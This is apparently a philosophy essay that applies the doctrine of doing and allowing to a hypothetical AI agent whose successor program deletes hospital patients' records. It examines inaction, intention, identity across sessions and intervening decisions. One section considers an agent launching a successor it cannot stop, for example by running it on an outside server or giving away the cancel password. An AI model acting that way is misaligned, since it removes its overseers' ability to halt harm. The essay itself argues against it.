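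Quinn says very little about what makes something an action. Bennett complains that Quinn's definition is useful only to people who already know which ways of behaving count as actions. People do know this in cases about boulders, but they may not in cases about software. If a server prompts the builder each hour to confirm whether to keep the program running, and the builder replies "no change", it may be unclear whether that reply is an action.

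*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* proposes a test that could help: whether the relevant fact about the agent's behaviour would still be true if the agent didn't exist. If there were no assassin, it would not be true that he pulled the trigger, so pulling the trigger is an action. It would still be true that he did not stop a second assassin from shooting, so that is an inaction. For the builder, the answer depends on what the server does if it gets no reply. If it would shut the program down, then sending "no change" keeps the program running and is an action. If it would keep the program running anyway, the message makes no difference. The fact that explains the loss is then that the builder did not cancel, which would be true even if the builder didn't exist, so it is an inaction.

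### Rescue III

Quinn adds an exception for harm done through an object. Without it, his account would class every failure to cancel as merely allowing harm. Muir (2001), in *A Defence of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, details a third rescue story that shows why Quinn wants the exception.

A rescuer is taking a train to save five people who will soon die without help. He has just taken over from the driver, and the train is on automatic control and will keep going unless he brakes. He sees a man trapped on the track ahead. If he stops, he will be too late to save the five, so he leaves the brakes alone, and the train kills the man.

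Quinn thinks the rescuer does harm, even though he has not moved and his own contribution looks like an inaction. The rescuer intends the train to keep moving, because otherwise it can't reach the five, and its movement kills the man. He doesn't intend the man's death and would be delighted if the man got free. But he could have stopped the train and deliberately left it running for his own purpose, so Quinn treats the train's action as the rescuer's contribution. Quinn says that this combination of control and intention "makes for a kind of complicity".

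As Woollard states the rule, a person does harm through an object if the object is under that person's control and the person intends the action by which it does the harm.

A fourth story removes the rescuer's intention that the train keep moving. There has been an explosion on the train, and stopping it would be slow and complicated. The rescuer sets it to run forward automatically and goes back to treat five badly wounded passengers. While he is with them, he learns that a man is trapped far ahead. He stays with the wounded, and the train kills the man. The rescuer has no use for the train's movement, since he could treat the passengers just as well if the brakes came on by accident. Quinn concludes that he merely allows the death.

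The question about the brakes is a practical test for Quinn's second condition. We can tell whether someone intends an object to keep going by asking whether an accidental stop would have served their purpose equally well.

### Wanting the deletion, and not minding it

In Cancellation, the builder can stop the program with a single command, so Quinn's first condition holds. Whether the second holds depends on why the builder does not stop it.

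Suppose first that the hospital has told the builder to free 50 gigabytes by noon, and the patients' records take up most of that space. The builder sees that the program is about to delete the records and lets it continue because it needs the deletion to meet the target. On Quinn's account, the builder therefore does harm through the program, just as the rescuer does through the train.

Now suppose the builder has no such target. It is restoring a failed backup and doesn't interrupt this work to send the command. A crash at 9:59 would have suited it equally well. Quinn's account implies that this builder merely allowed the loss. It may still have behaved very badly, since 200 patients' records matter more than a short delay to a backup.

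The builder may also want the program to continue without wanting the records gone. Perhaps the program has to work through its list in order, and the records come before the temporary files the builder needs removed. This case is the closest match to Rescue III, where the rescuer wants the train to reach the five but does not want the man on the track killed. Quinn would say that the builder does harm, because the builder intends the program to continue and it can do so only by deleting the records.

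Muir thinks this part of the account is wrong. She adds a second bomb to the explosion story, near the wounded passengers. It will go off if the train stops. The rescuer now needs the train to keep moving while he treats them, so by Quinn's test he does harm to the man on the track. Muir finds it hard to believe that the second bomb could make it wrong to stay with the wounded if staying was permissible without it.

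This could easily happen with software. Suppose the storage program also has the hospital's appointment book open, and stopping it abruptly would corrupt the book. A builder that leaves the program running to protect the appointments needs it to keep running, so by Quinn's test it does harm to the patients whose records disappear. A builder that leaves it running out of indifference merely allows the same loss. Quinn can reply that doing harm is sometimes justified, but it is odd that the builder with the better reason needs the stronger justification.

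Muir proposes asking whether the rescuer could achieve his aim if the man on the track came to no harm. She says he could in the explosion stories but not in Rescue III, where the train must run the man over to reach the five. This seems mistaken, because if the man worked himself free in time, the train would still reach the five. Her question therefore doesn't separate the cases, although her objection to Quinn still stands.

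To meet Quinn's second condition, a builder must also be able to intend something. Woollard reports a dispute about whether machines can. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that intentional action requires consciousness, which they think autonomous machines will lack for at least the near future. Christian List argues that machines can have beliefs and desires in the sense that matters for action. If Talbot and his colleagues are right, no builder without consciousness could do harm through an object in Quinn's sense, however much its task depended on the deletion. We could still answer the question about an accidental stop, because it concerns only whether a crash would have got in the way of the builder's task.

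### A rolling log and a skidding car

Woollard accepts Quinn's central idea that people can do harm through objects while doing nothing themselves. But she doubts that control and intention are the right conditions for this, and she gives a counterexample to each.

In Rolling Log, a man sees a log rolling down a steep hill towards his enemy at the bottom. He could stop it by putting a large stone in its way, but he wants his enemy to suffer, so he does nothing. The log hits the enemy and hurts him badly. The man can stop the log and intends it to do harm, yet he seems only to allow the injury. His inaction may be wrong, but not because it breaks a rule against doing harm. If this is right, Quinn's two conditions are not sufficient for doing harm.

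A defender of Quinn might answer that the man doesn't control the log, since he can only block it. But according to Muir, Quinn thought it made no difference in Rescue III whether the person was driving the train or standing beside the track with access to a braking device. Someone beside the track can only stop the train. If that counts as controlling the train, then the man who can block the log with a stone controls the log.

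The same problem arises if another department's program is about to delete the patients' records and the builder happens to have permission to cancel anything on the server. The builder lets the program run because it wants the space the records take up. Quinn's conditions both seem to hold, but the builder is much like the man on the hill, because it is taking advantage of a harm it had no part in causing.

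In Woollard's other case, a car skids into a pedestrian because the driver is distracted or too frightened to swerve. The driver doesn't intend the car to carry on, and would have been relieved if it had stopped, but we would still say that he did harm. This suggests that doing harm doesn't require intention.

This case is less clear than the log because the driver had been driving. Foot could say that he did harm by setting the car in motion and keeping it moving, without appealing to what the car does on his behalf. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids this difficulty. Someone has a light vehicle whose brakes have failed, and must hold tight to a tree to keep it from hitting a pedestrian. The encyclopedia treats holding on as a physically difficult way to avoid killing rather than a way to save a life. If so, the owner who lets go kills the pedestrian, though he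 never drove at anyone and doesn't want the vehicle to roll.

### When the successor acts for the builder

Woollard proposes instead that we do what an object does when we are sufficiently identified with it. The driver's car, unlike a passing log, works as an extension of his body, so he does what the car does.

Woollard doesn't offer a general test for identification, and thinks it rests partly on convention. People have had a long time to get used to ordinary cars and generally know who answers for what a car does, but they have no such settled understanding of driverless cars. Society could decide to treat a human as doing whatever the car does, or to treat the car as an agent in its own right. Woollard insists that such a convention would be a genuine extension of morality, and that some choices would be better than others. If a driverless car is taking a patient to hospital and a pedestrian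 is trapped on the narrow road ahead, the car must stop, even though the patient will die. The simplest explanation is that carrying on would count as doing harm, even with no human driving.

For AI successors, the idea is most plausible when the second agent works on the builder's behalf. Suppose the storage program carries out part of a job that the hospital gave to the builder, uses the builder's account and permissions, and takes corrections from it. Woollard cites Sven Nyholm's view that when people can adjust a machine's settings and switch it off, the machine acts as a supervised partner rather than on its own. A builder that can do these things to its successor is in a similar supervisory position. It would then do harm when the program deletes the records, even in Cancellation, and even if it was merely busy with a backup. (The comparison with a car assumes that the program makes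 no real decisions of its own.)

This account handles cases where one agent happens to be able to stop another better than Quinn's does. Under it, a builder with permission to cancel a different department's program isn't identified with that program, whatever the builder hopes the program will do. And having had no use for the harm doesn't by itself excuse a negligent supervisor.

Identification also has problems. The rescuer who sets the train to run forward and goes back to the wounded is still in charge of the train. If we identify him with the train as we identify a driver with his car, he kills the man on the track, but Quinn's view that he lets the man die seems at least as natural. Identification also explains very little if our only evidence for it is that we already think someone did the harm. For cars, convention provides independent evidence. A hospital could provide some for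 software, for instance by ruling that an agent answers for everything that runs under its account. Without such a rule, shared tasks and permissions make a reasonable but inconclusive case for identification.

### Choosing the default

Without identification, Foot's account implies that the builder does harm in Renewal but merely allows it in Cancellation, even though the two cases differ only in a setting. This is uncomfortable, and it raises the question of whether a builder could make its conduct easier to justify by changing the setting.

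Israeli law relies on a change of this kind, though with a machine that protects life. A 2005 law lets dying patients discontinue treatments that come in separate sessions, such as dialysis, but forbids doctors to disconnect continuous life support, such as a ventilator. *Rethinking the withholding/withdrawing distinction* explains that the law also permits stopping a continuous treatment once it has become a discrete one. *Beyond cultural stereotyping* describes a proposal to make this change with a timer. When the timer runs out, someone has to restart the treatment, and declining to do so is only an omission. *End-of-Life Care in Israel* criticises the law for relying on "legal artifices" that hide real restrictions on patients' rights.

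Foot's account gives no reason to want such a timer, since she would count both switching off a ventilator and not restarting it as allowing harm. Unless the "special amendments" Quinn promised would cover the case, the timer matters on his account because it replaces an action with an inaction.

Foot remarks that a respirator that had to be restarted every day would raise the same moral problems as one that runs until someone turns it off. Her remark doesn't extend to the storage program, because the respirator protects someone and the storage program is the danger. Whether the storage program keeps running by default is therefore decisive.

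The result is less worrying once we ask who chose the setting. Suppose that at nine o'clock the builder itself switches the program from hourly renewal to running until cancelled. It has then granted the program every later hour at once. One person might keep a dying fire going by pouring on gasoline every hour, and another by opening a pipe that feeds it until somebody closes the valve. Both have sustained the fire. Likewise, the builder that changes the setting sustains the sequence, but does so at nine rather than at ten. If the technician chose the setting before the builder arrived, the builder has sustained nothing, and it seems fair to judge the builder differently.

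It also matters whose resources the program uses. If a man gives to a charity by standing order, learns that it is a front for kidnappers, and leaves the order in place, he is still paying them. It would be strange to say that he merely allows them to receive his money. A program that uses computing time allotted to the builder resembles the standing order, even if it runs until cancelled, but one that the hospital funds separately does not.

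Changing the default changes how much the builder knows when it acts. Under the long-running setting, the builder acts only at nine, when it may have no idea that the program will ever reach the patients' records, so it may be blameless for that action. With hourly renewal, it has to act again at ten, after it has seen the list. A builder that switches to the long-running setting to avoid deciding with that knowledge is already at fault at nine, but one that switches for convenience may not be.

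People who set up these systems therefore have a reason to make computing time expire unless someone renews it, because keeping a harmful program running for long would then require action. But useful programs would expire too. If the hospital's nightly backup ran only if the builder kept renewing it, the builder could leave every record unprotected by doing nothing, like the man who did not refuel his neighbour's furnace.

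## Failing to stop a successor one has launched

Suppose the hospital's builder itself wrote the storage program and started it at nine o'clock, with no reason to expect trouble. The program runs until someone cancels it. At two o'clock the builder sees that in ten minutes the program will delete the records of 200 patients. It could stop the program with one command, but doesn't.

If a technician had launched the program, the builder's silence would be forbearing to prevent. But Foot limits allowing to sequences that the person's own agency did not start, and the builder started this one by launching the program. Woollard notes in her review of Ingmar Persson's *From Morality to the End of Reason* (2013) that McMahan similarly thinks someone lets a person die only if they did not cause that person's need for help. These conditions exclude the builder's silence from ordinary cases of allowing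 harm, but they don't settle how hard it is to justify.

If the records disappear, the builder will have done harm by launching the program, however we classify the builder's later silence. The silence still matters because at two o'clock the launch is over and may have been blameless. The builder can then decide only whether to stop the program and what to give up to stop it.

### Poisoner and Spasm

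Jason Hanna discusses failures of this kind in *Doing, Allowing, and the Moral Relevance of the Past* (2014) and *Enabling Harm, Doing Harm, and Undoing One's Own Behavior* (2015). In his case Poisoner, Agent put a lethal dose of poison in a teapot this morning. Victim drinks from it every afternoon and will die unless Agent warns him now. Hanna points out that if she doesn't warn him, she fails to prevent her earlier act from becoming a killing, but this failure is not itself a killing. He calls it letting oneself do harm.

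The builder is in Agent's position. Until ten past two, its launch of the successor has not harmed the patients. By staying silent, the builder lets that launch become the act that destroyed their records.

A person can also let herself do harm that she has not yet begun. In Persson's case Spasm, Agent feels a spasm starting in her finger. If she doesn't suppress it, her finger will pull the trigger of a gun and kill Vic. An AI builder might contain a routine that restarts any crashed program. Suppose the storage program has crashed, and the builder notices that the routine is about to restart it. If the builder does nothing, its own code will launch the program without any further decision.

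Persson thinks such cases lead the doctrine of doing and allowing into paradox. If Agent may let Vic be killed, it seems that she may let herself kill him. Yet if it would be wrong for her to kill Vic, it is surely wrong for her to let herself kill him. Woollard replies that defenders of the doctrine only ever meant to be lenient about *merely* letting someone die, which excludes cases in which the person who allows the death also does the killing. But she agrees that they must still say something about those cases.

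### One's own victim, and the stranger on the road

Suppose Agent has poisoned Victim's tea and can either warn Victim or pull two strangers out of a pond, but has no time for both. If somebody else had poisoned the tea, she should save the two strangers. Hanna and Charlotte Franziska Unruh think Agent must warn Victim because she poisoned the tea herself. Persson calls this intuition the self-other divide because it treats a person's own agency differently from everyone else's. Unruh's *Letting Climate Change* (2021) is the fullest attempt to fit these cases into the doctrine.

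In the hospital, another company's program might be about to delete the records of 400 patients just as the builder's successor reaches the records of its 200. The builder has time to stop only one program. If it had launched neither, it should save the 400 patients' records. According to the self-other divide, it should stop its own successor instead.

How Agent came to poison the tea seems to make little difference. Unruh thinks Agent must warn Victim even if she was merely careless, or hid the poison in the teapot because it was the only place safe from a Mad Poisoner. So a builder that tested its successor thoroughly before launching it would still have to stop the successor first.

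Not everyone shares the intuition. *Debate with Truth-Teller Part 1*, a blog post attacking constraints on doing harm, describes a man who plants a bomb in a park and then repents. He finds two more bombs that other people planted, each of which will kill one person, and he has time to defuse either his own or the other two. The post says he should obviously defuse the other two. The bomb case is closer to the hospital case than the pond case is, because somebody launched the other company's program, whereas nobody threw the strangers into the water.

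The bomb case does suggest that the self-other divide matters less than the pond case implies, but it doesn't show that the divide is irrelevant. If there were only one other bomb, most of us would expect the man to deal with his own rather than toss a coin.

Now suppose two people are about to drink the poisoned tea, and Agent can reach them in time only by driving over a stranger trapped on the road. Hanna and Unruh think she may not do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same verdict when five people are about to drink. That verdict would be odd if failing to warn them counted as killing them, because Agent would then be like Foot's tram driver, who should kill one rather than five. Persson calls this second intuition the present-self focus, since it gives priority to what a person does now over what she has already done.

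The builder would face this choice if the cancel command stopped working and it could halt its successor only by wiping a disk that holds the sole copy of 50 maternity records. It may not destroy those records to keep its own launch from causing the loss of 200. The comparison with the tram driver might still hold if the builder were operating the successor as a driver operates a tram, but a program that runs on its own is more like the poisoned tea.

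The two intuitions suggest different views of how hard it is to justify letting oneself do harm. If it were as hard as justifying doing harm, the builder could permissibly wipe the disk, and if it were only as hard as justifying allowing harm, the builder could permissibly abandon its own 200 patients for somebody else's 400.

### A non-standard doing or a non-standard allowing

Unruh first considers treating the failure as part of a doing that extends over time. On this view, the builder's harmful conduct begins with the launch at nine and includes its silence at two. This explains why the builder must attend to its own successor first, but to explain why the builder must not wipe the disk, the view needs a further argument that present conduct has special importance.

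People usually have more control over what they are doing now than over what they did earlier or will do later. Woollard adds that a present action reflects what the person is deciding now, whereas she can only limit the effects of an earlier one.

Unruh doubts that this is enough, because of Hanna's Two Buttons case. Last week, Agent started a threat that is about to kill five people. Five minutes ago she pressed button 1, which will save the five but kill someone else. She can now press button 2, which would stop what button 1 started, so that the one survives and the five die. Agent created both threats in the past, so the importance of present action can't explain why one might matter more than the other.

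Unruh argues that our intuitions follow the order of the actions, not their distance from the present. She tests this by moving the story into the future. Agent knows that she will start the threat to the five and then press button 1, and she can disable the button now. If actions closer to the present mattered more, she should care most about the threat to the five, which she will start sooner, and leave the button working so that she can save them. But disabling it seems permissible, since pressing it would be wrong. Unruh concludes that it is worse to let oneself start a new threat than to leave alone a threat one has already started.

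This is a bigger problem for the argument about present action than for the idea of an extended doing. But it still leaves that idea without a good explanation of why the focus is on the present self.

Unruh prefers to classify letting oneself do harm as a non-standard way of allowing it. Taken by itself, what the builder does at two o'clock looks just like allowing. But the builder's launch also connects it to the harm, and its silence settles whether that launch will turn out to have done harm. This classification makes the present-self focus easy to explain, because people generally may not do harm to avoid allowing it, but the self-other divide then needs explaining.

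Allowing harm is harder to justify in some cases than in others, such as when the victim is a friend or helping would be easy. Unruh argues that such factors don't account for Poisoner, because Agent should save Victim first even if he is a stranger and somebody pressured her into poisoning the tea.

She also mentions a third option, that letting oneself do harm falls between doing and allowing harm, and calls this "dallowing". She rejects it because it leaves open how much harder dallowing would be to justify than allowing harm, or how much easier than doing harm.

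### Duties to people one has put at risk

To explain the self-other divide, Unruh argues that Agent wrongs Victim by exposing him to the poison, even before he drinks it, and so owes him special protection. Hanna had considered this idea and granted that such duties would have about the right strength. They would require people to help their own victims before strangers, but would not permit them to kill innocent people to do so.

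The idea fits well with Foot's account, although Unruh doesn't present it that way. A builder that launches a dangerous program could acquire a positive duty to the people the program endangers. Like a parent's duty to feed a child, this duty could be strict without permitting the builder to harm anyone else. If the builder then fails to stop the program, it allows harm in breach of that duty.

Hanna nevertheless rejects the idea, using the example of a violent sleepwalker. The sleepwalker could buy an expensive drug that would stop her from attacking anyone, or give the money to a charity that would prevent much more harm. Hanna thinks the sleepwalker should buy the drug but can't owe this to her victims, because she has no victims yet.

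Unruh replies that people can also have duties to those they will foreseeably wrong. Someone prone to drunk driving should book a taxi before going out, even if the fare could have saved a life elsewhere. If this is right, a builder that knows its restart routine will relaunch a faulty program tomorrow should disable the routine today, while the patients' records are still safe.

Another objection is that the builder had no reason for suspicion at nine o'clock, so it is hard to see how launching the program wronged anybody. Unruh imagines that Agent poisoned the tea only because one of the victims had mislabelled a jar of arsenic. As soon as Agent finds out, she should still go back to save the people at the teapot. Unruh compares her to Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child despite taking every precaution and should accept some responsibility.

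The verdict is plausible, but it makes it harder to claim that Agent has wronged anyone. It would be simpler to say that her duty comes from having put people in danger, whether or not she was wrong to do so. That the builder was innocent at nine would then affect how harshly to judge the launch, but would not weaken its duty to stop the successor at two.

### The charge of self-indulgence

Persson thinks the self-other divide has "an air of repulsive moral self-indulgence". He asks why people should care especially about the rights they violate themselves, rather than about all violations in proportion to their seriousness. If a builder saves its own 200 patients to avoid having done harm itself, and so leaves another 400 without records, the 400 could reasonably complain.

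Woollard answers that the permission to allow harm exists to protect people from having to put their bodies and belongings at the service of anyone who needs them. Someone who must deal with a danger she created is not at others' service in the same way, which justifies demanding a greater sacrifice from Agent than from a passer-by. It is less clear that this justifies saving one victim instead of two when either rescue would require the same sacrifice from Agent.

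Unruh's duties answer the charge more directly, because they concern the victims rather than the agent's moral record. Suppose the builder could arrange for another program to delete the same 200 patient records one minute before the successor reached them. This would satisfy an agent that cared only about its own moral record, but it would not fulfil a duty to protect the patients, who would still lose their records.

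However, the duties don't determine how many strangers one should leave unsaved to save one's own victim. Unruh finds this question difficult. In a variant called Potential Poisoner, Agent isn't sure whether she put arsenic or sugar in the tea. She can either go back to the tea or save five strangers who she knows have swallowed arsenic. Unruh's intuition is that Agent may go back to the tea even if she is only 75 per cent sure that she poisoned it. Similarly, a builder with an incomplete log could be unsure whether it launched the program now heading for the records. It is hard to believe that a one-in-four chance that it launched nothing should matter so little when other patients are certain to lose their records without its help.

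Persson argues that it can't matter morally whether a spasm comes from inside a person or from outside. Bennett doubts that a spasm is something a person does at all, while Woollard thinks people have a special responsibility for what their bodies do. Persson's point is harder to reject when applied to software. An engineer could put the restart routine inside the builder or run it as a separate scheduler on the same server, and it would restart the same programs either way. If the builder knows about the routine and can disable it, the code's location seems a poor reason to judge the builder differently. It would be more reasonable to ask who set the routine up and whom it endangers.

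### Launching a successor that cannot be stopped

Two Buttons also raises the practical question of whether Agent should now press button 2. Suppose the builder wrongly starts a repair program that will move the 200 records out of the successor's reach but overwrite the 50 maternity records in the process. The builder can still cancel the repair, which would save the 50 and lose the 200.

Hanna expects defenders of the doctrine to say that the builder must cancel. It would be strange to forbid the builder to start the repair but permit it to let the repair finish when it could easily cancel. Unruh suggests that the opposite answer is also defensible, because once the repair is under way, the 200 records are no longer under threat, and cancelling would put them back in danger. *Debate with Truth-Teller Part 1* likewise holds that someone who wrongly diverts a runaway trolley from five people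 towards one should not switch it back.

The answer may depend on how far the repair has got. If the program has not yet moved any records, the 200 are as exposed as before, and a builder that cancels only abandons a rescue it should never have begun. If they have already reached a safe disk and cancelling would copy them back, the builder would be creating a new danger, much as it would by opening a sandbox. In Hanna's story, button 2 interrupts a process that has not yet saved anyone, which favours his answer.

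Unruh complicates this with a case called Third Button. Agent foresees the whole situation and can press a button that disables button 2 in advance, which would leave her unable to interfere after she presses button 1. If she ought to use button 2 when the time comes, it seems she ought not to disable it. If using it would be wrong, disabling it seems permissible, because she only removes her own option to act wrongly. Unruh finds nothing in the doctrine that decides between these answers.

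A builder that launches a successor it cannot later stop presses something like the third button. It might, for example, run the successor on an outside server or give away the only password that can cancel it. At two o'clock the builder sees the same list of records but has no command to send. Because it has made the harm impossible to stop, it isn't forbearing to prevent anything in Foot's sense, and so it has avoided ever letting itself do harm.

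This is less of a loophole than it seems, because the builder still did harm by launching the successor, and did so after removing a safeguard. If Unruh is right about the drunk driver, the builder also had a duty in the morning to the people it could foresee endangering, which included keeping some way to stop the program. Agent knows exactly what she will face and which option she is giving up, but a builder usually can't predict what its successor will do, which is a strong reason to keep the ability to cancel.

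In exceptional cases, a builder may reasonably give up the power to stop its successor. Suppose the successor is copying records to a safe disk, an interruption halfway would corrupt them, and the builder expects someone to trick it into cancelling the copy.

### Is it still the same builder?

All of this assumes that the same builder launched the program and fails to stop it. For Unruh, an agent lets itself do harm only if it can affect the outcome and is identifiable as the agent that performed the earlier action. Her example is a city council that bought cheap switchboards for its trains years ago and now declines to replace the faulty ones. The council lets itself do harm, while a pressure group that could have pushed for new switchboards but had no part in buying the old ones merely allows harm. Unruh thinks a government can meet the condition even after all its members have changed.

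AI agents often run on a language model, a program that produces text and retains nothing from one session to the next unless other software stores it. According to *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), any lasting identity has to be reconstructed from those stored records. Suppose the builder's morning session ends at noon. At one o'clock a new session starts with the same instructions, the same permissions, and a log recording that the builder launched the storage program at nine. Did the builder in the afternoon session launch it?

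One prominent view suggests that the afternoon builder did not launch the successor. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not to the model or the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that philosophers writing on the question tend to favour such views. If a new conversation brings a new agent, the afternoon builder is a bystander. The answer might change if the log carries enough of the earlier conversation forward for the two conversations to count as the same thread.

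Engineers may draw the boundary elsewhere. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, identify a long-lived agent with its identity record, memory, code, prompts and tools. They treat the language model, the server and the chat channel as replaceable. On their account, an agent that resumes work in a new session is the same agent if it reloads the same stored state. They say they are not making a claim about personhood.

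Their boundary fits Unruh's condition better. The condition requires an agent that can answer for earlier actions, and Unruh already accepts institutions that know their own past mostly from files. The narrower view would also let a builder escape its duties by opening a new session. If Agent lost her memory at noon and then found a note in her own handwriting about the poisoned tea, she could hardly claim to owe Victim only what she owes a stranger. An afternoon session that reads the log is in much the same position. A session that never opens the log may have an excuse, but it is still the builder that launched the program.

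It matters when the builder copies itself, because only a copy made after the launch will remember it. Zhao and Zhao point out that two copies of an agent will carry the same name and identification number, so these can't show which copy is the agent's unique continuation. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) similarly allows that two systems can have the same functional self and still be separate subjects.

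A copy from eight o'clock that works elsewhere is most like a twin. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose identifying AI agents by their goals. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty, who are both content as long as either gets what she wants, and argue that the law must treat such twins as one agent to deter them. That may be sensible for deterrence, but it doesn't give the twins a shared past, so if Anna poisons someone, Betty hasn't, even if she approves.

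But if the copies do one job together under one account, they resemble the members of the city council. The group launched the program, so any copy that can stop it should treat the 200 patients as people the group has put at risk.

The accounts disagree most about new versions. Suppose the storage program runs for a month, and during that time the hospital moves the builder to a different language model but leaves its memory, code and tasks in place. Zhao and Zhao would call this a migration of the same agent. They moved an agent of their own from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and it kept its identity record, memory and task numbers. In *This Is So Claude!* (2026), however, Beckmann and Butlin defend the view that a change of model ends the virtual instance even if the conversation continues.

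The city council again seems the better guide to assigning responsibility. A new version can be held responsible for the launch if it takes over the old one's work, records and permissions, much as a newly elected council is responsible for the switchboards, but not if it starts with an empty memory and none of the old tasks. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw an AI's boundary, one of which is to identify it with the model itself. That boundary would be far too broad here, because the builder would count as letting itself do harm whenever it failed to stop a program that the same model had launched in another city.

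A new version may have to stop the program even if it is not the same agent that launched it. If the hospital has put it in charge of storage, it has a positive duty to protect the records, as a nurse on the night shift must look after patients whom the day shift admitted. But it owes this duty equally to every patient, so the duty gives it no reason to protect the 200 patients' records before those of a larger group threatened by somebody else's program.

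## Whether the successor's own decisions break the sequence

A cart released on a hill has no say in where it goes, but an AI agent often works out for itself how to carry out a task. Suppose the hospital's builder launches a successor to free some space. The successor looks through the storage, compares several ways of doing the job and decides to delete the records of 200 patients. Someone could defend the builder with this argument:

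1. When a second agent freely decides to do something harmful, that decision starts a new harmful sequence.
2. The successor freely decided to delete the records.
3. So the builder did not initiate the sequence that destroyed the records, and at most enabled it.

The last step concludes more than the premises support, even if both are true. Enabling in Foot's sense requires removing a barrier, and a builder can make an agent and set it to work without removing one. If the builder did not initiate the harm, none of Foot's four relations clearly describes what it did. Still, if both premises are true, the builder has a reason to deny having done the harm, so both need testing.

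### Intervening acts and innocent agents

Lawyers have a version of the first premise. They call a later act that relieves an earlier actor of responsibility a *novus actus interveniens* (new intervening act). In the classic statement of the doctrine, the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention by a second person normally has this effect. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a critical study of the doctrine, discusses a leading English example, *Kennedy (no 2)*, in which a man supplied a drug to an addict, who injected himself with it and died. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the supplier had not caused the death because the addict had made his own decision to inject.

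The doctrine of innocent agency covers people who don't know what they are doing. CLIC's *The Defendant's Conduct*, a guide to Hong Kong law, gives the example of someone who hands poison to A, who unwittingly gives it to B. If B dies, the supplier is liable for the killing. The legal scholar Glanville Williams explains in *Innocent Agency and Causation* (1992) that such a supplier is the perpetrator, not an accessory to something A did.

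So if the successor resembles the addict, the builder has a defence, and if it resembles A, the builder did the harm.

English judges have not applied Hart and Honoré's rule consistently. In one case, the victim of an attack refused a life-saving blood transfusion for religious reasons. The refusal was carefully considered, but it did not break the chain of causation between the attack and the death. In another, a suspect used someone as a human shield, and a police officer fired and killed the hostage. The officer's shot did not break the chain either, although it was voluntary and careless enough to support a civil claim for negligence.

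*Novus Actus and Beyond* suggests one way to reconcile the transfusion case with *Kennedy*. The attacker forced the victim to make some decision about treatment, whereas the supplier put no pressure on the addict. On this view, a later decision is less likely to break the chain of causation if the first person created the need for it. A builder typically has more influence than either defendant, because it gives the successor its task and may also write the instructions the successor uses to make decisions.

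Hart and Honoré's rule also doesn't apply to many successors, because it covers only a second person "who intends to exploit the situation created by the first" and is not acting in concert with the first. A successor that deletes files because the builder told it to free some space is carrying out the builder's task, not exploiting the situation for purposes of its own.

Even when a second person's decision breaks the chain of causation, the first person may still be guilty as an accomplice. A court's finding that the chain was broken therefore doesn't show that the first person merely allowed the harm.

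### Does the successor decide?

In a 1989 article, Williams listed the conditions a later actor must meet to replace an earlier one as the person responsible. The later actor must have reached responsible years, be of sound mind, know fully what they are doing, and not be acting under pressure that results from the first actor's conduct. Williams was writing about people, and it is hard to say what "responsible years" would mean for a program. But his list shows that the second premise requires more of a program than selecting one option from several, which even a thermostat does.

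Talbot, Jenkins and Purves think that no machine in the near future will meet the standard. Woollard reports that they place events on a continuum from the intentional acts of full moral agents to natural disasters such as earthquakes, with what autonomous machines do nearer the earthquakes. They argue that intentional action requires consciousness, because acting for a reason requires a belief or desire, which only a conscious being can have.

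If they are right, the successor makes no decision that could break the sequence. They draw a similar conclusion about a programmer who designs and deploys a machine to kill a woman called Agatha. They find it hard to see this as less wrong than killing her directly, because the programmer's intentional action is so clearly connected with her death. Woollard points out that they focus on people who deliberately program a machine to violate rights, and that they may not take the same view of people who merely fail to program it to respect those rights.

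Their argument has an awkward consequence for the hospital case, where the builder is also a machine. If the successor is more like an earthquake than an agent, then presumably the builder is too, and the nearest agents are the people who deployed the builder. We could still trace the harmful sequence back to the builder's launch, as we can trace a forest fire to a lightning strike, but that wouldn't settle whether moral constraints apply to what a machine does.

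Christian List disagrees with Talbot and his colleagues about what agency requires. He thinks a state counts as a belief or a desire because of the role it plays in guiding behaviour. He compares AI systems with companies, which can have aims, act on them and answer for the results, although Woollard notes in *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* that companies have no subjective experience. List thinks engineers could feasibly design some driverless cars to make moral judgements and bear responsibility.

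However, List distinguishes moral agents from merely intentional ones. He thinks regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are moral agents or someone has arranged to take on the liability. A merely intentional successor could choose to delete the records because that is the quickest way to free space, yet be unable to understand why deleting them would be wrong. It would be like a small child whom an adult sends to take something from a shop, where the adult commits the theft even though the child takes the item intentionally.

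A successor that does understand right and wrong may still lack information. Suppose the builder labelled the folder of patients' records "duplicates", and the successor believes the label. Then it is in the same position as A with the poison, however sophisticated its reasoning.

*Field*, another case in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, bears on how much a successor must know for its decision to count as informed. A man who stood to inherit from his victim encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky, hoping it would kill him. The victim, who knew he was drinking whisky, died from the alcohol together with a sedative. The trial judge told the jury that the victim's decision was "informed" only if he also knew that the drink was intended to kill him, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. By that standard, a successor that knows what the files are, but not that the builder wants them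 gone, has not made an informed decision. The article objects that the man's intentions did not make the whisky any different from what the victim thought it was. That seems right, and the builder's intentions likewise do not make the files any different from what the successor thinks they are.

The second premise is therefore plausible only for a successor that can make moral judgements, knows that the files are patients' records and could have left them alone. Current language models can usually explain why destroying medical records would be wrong. Someone who agrees with List could take this ability as evidence of moral judgement, but someone who agrees with Talbot would reply that an explanation without experience behind it is only text.

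### Handing over the wheel

If the successor does meet the standard, Foot's second rescue story can help test whether its free decision clears the builder. In that story, the rescue party may not drive over the trapped man to reach the five people in danger. Suppose the leader accepts this but gives the wheel to a colleague who she knows will drive over him. The colleague decides freely and knows what he is doing. If his decision meant that the leader had merely allowed the death, the five lives saved could justify her handing over the wheel, which is very hard to believe.

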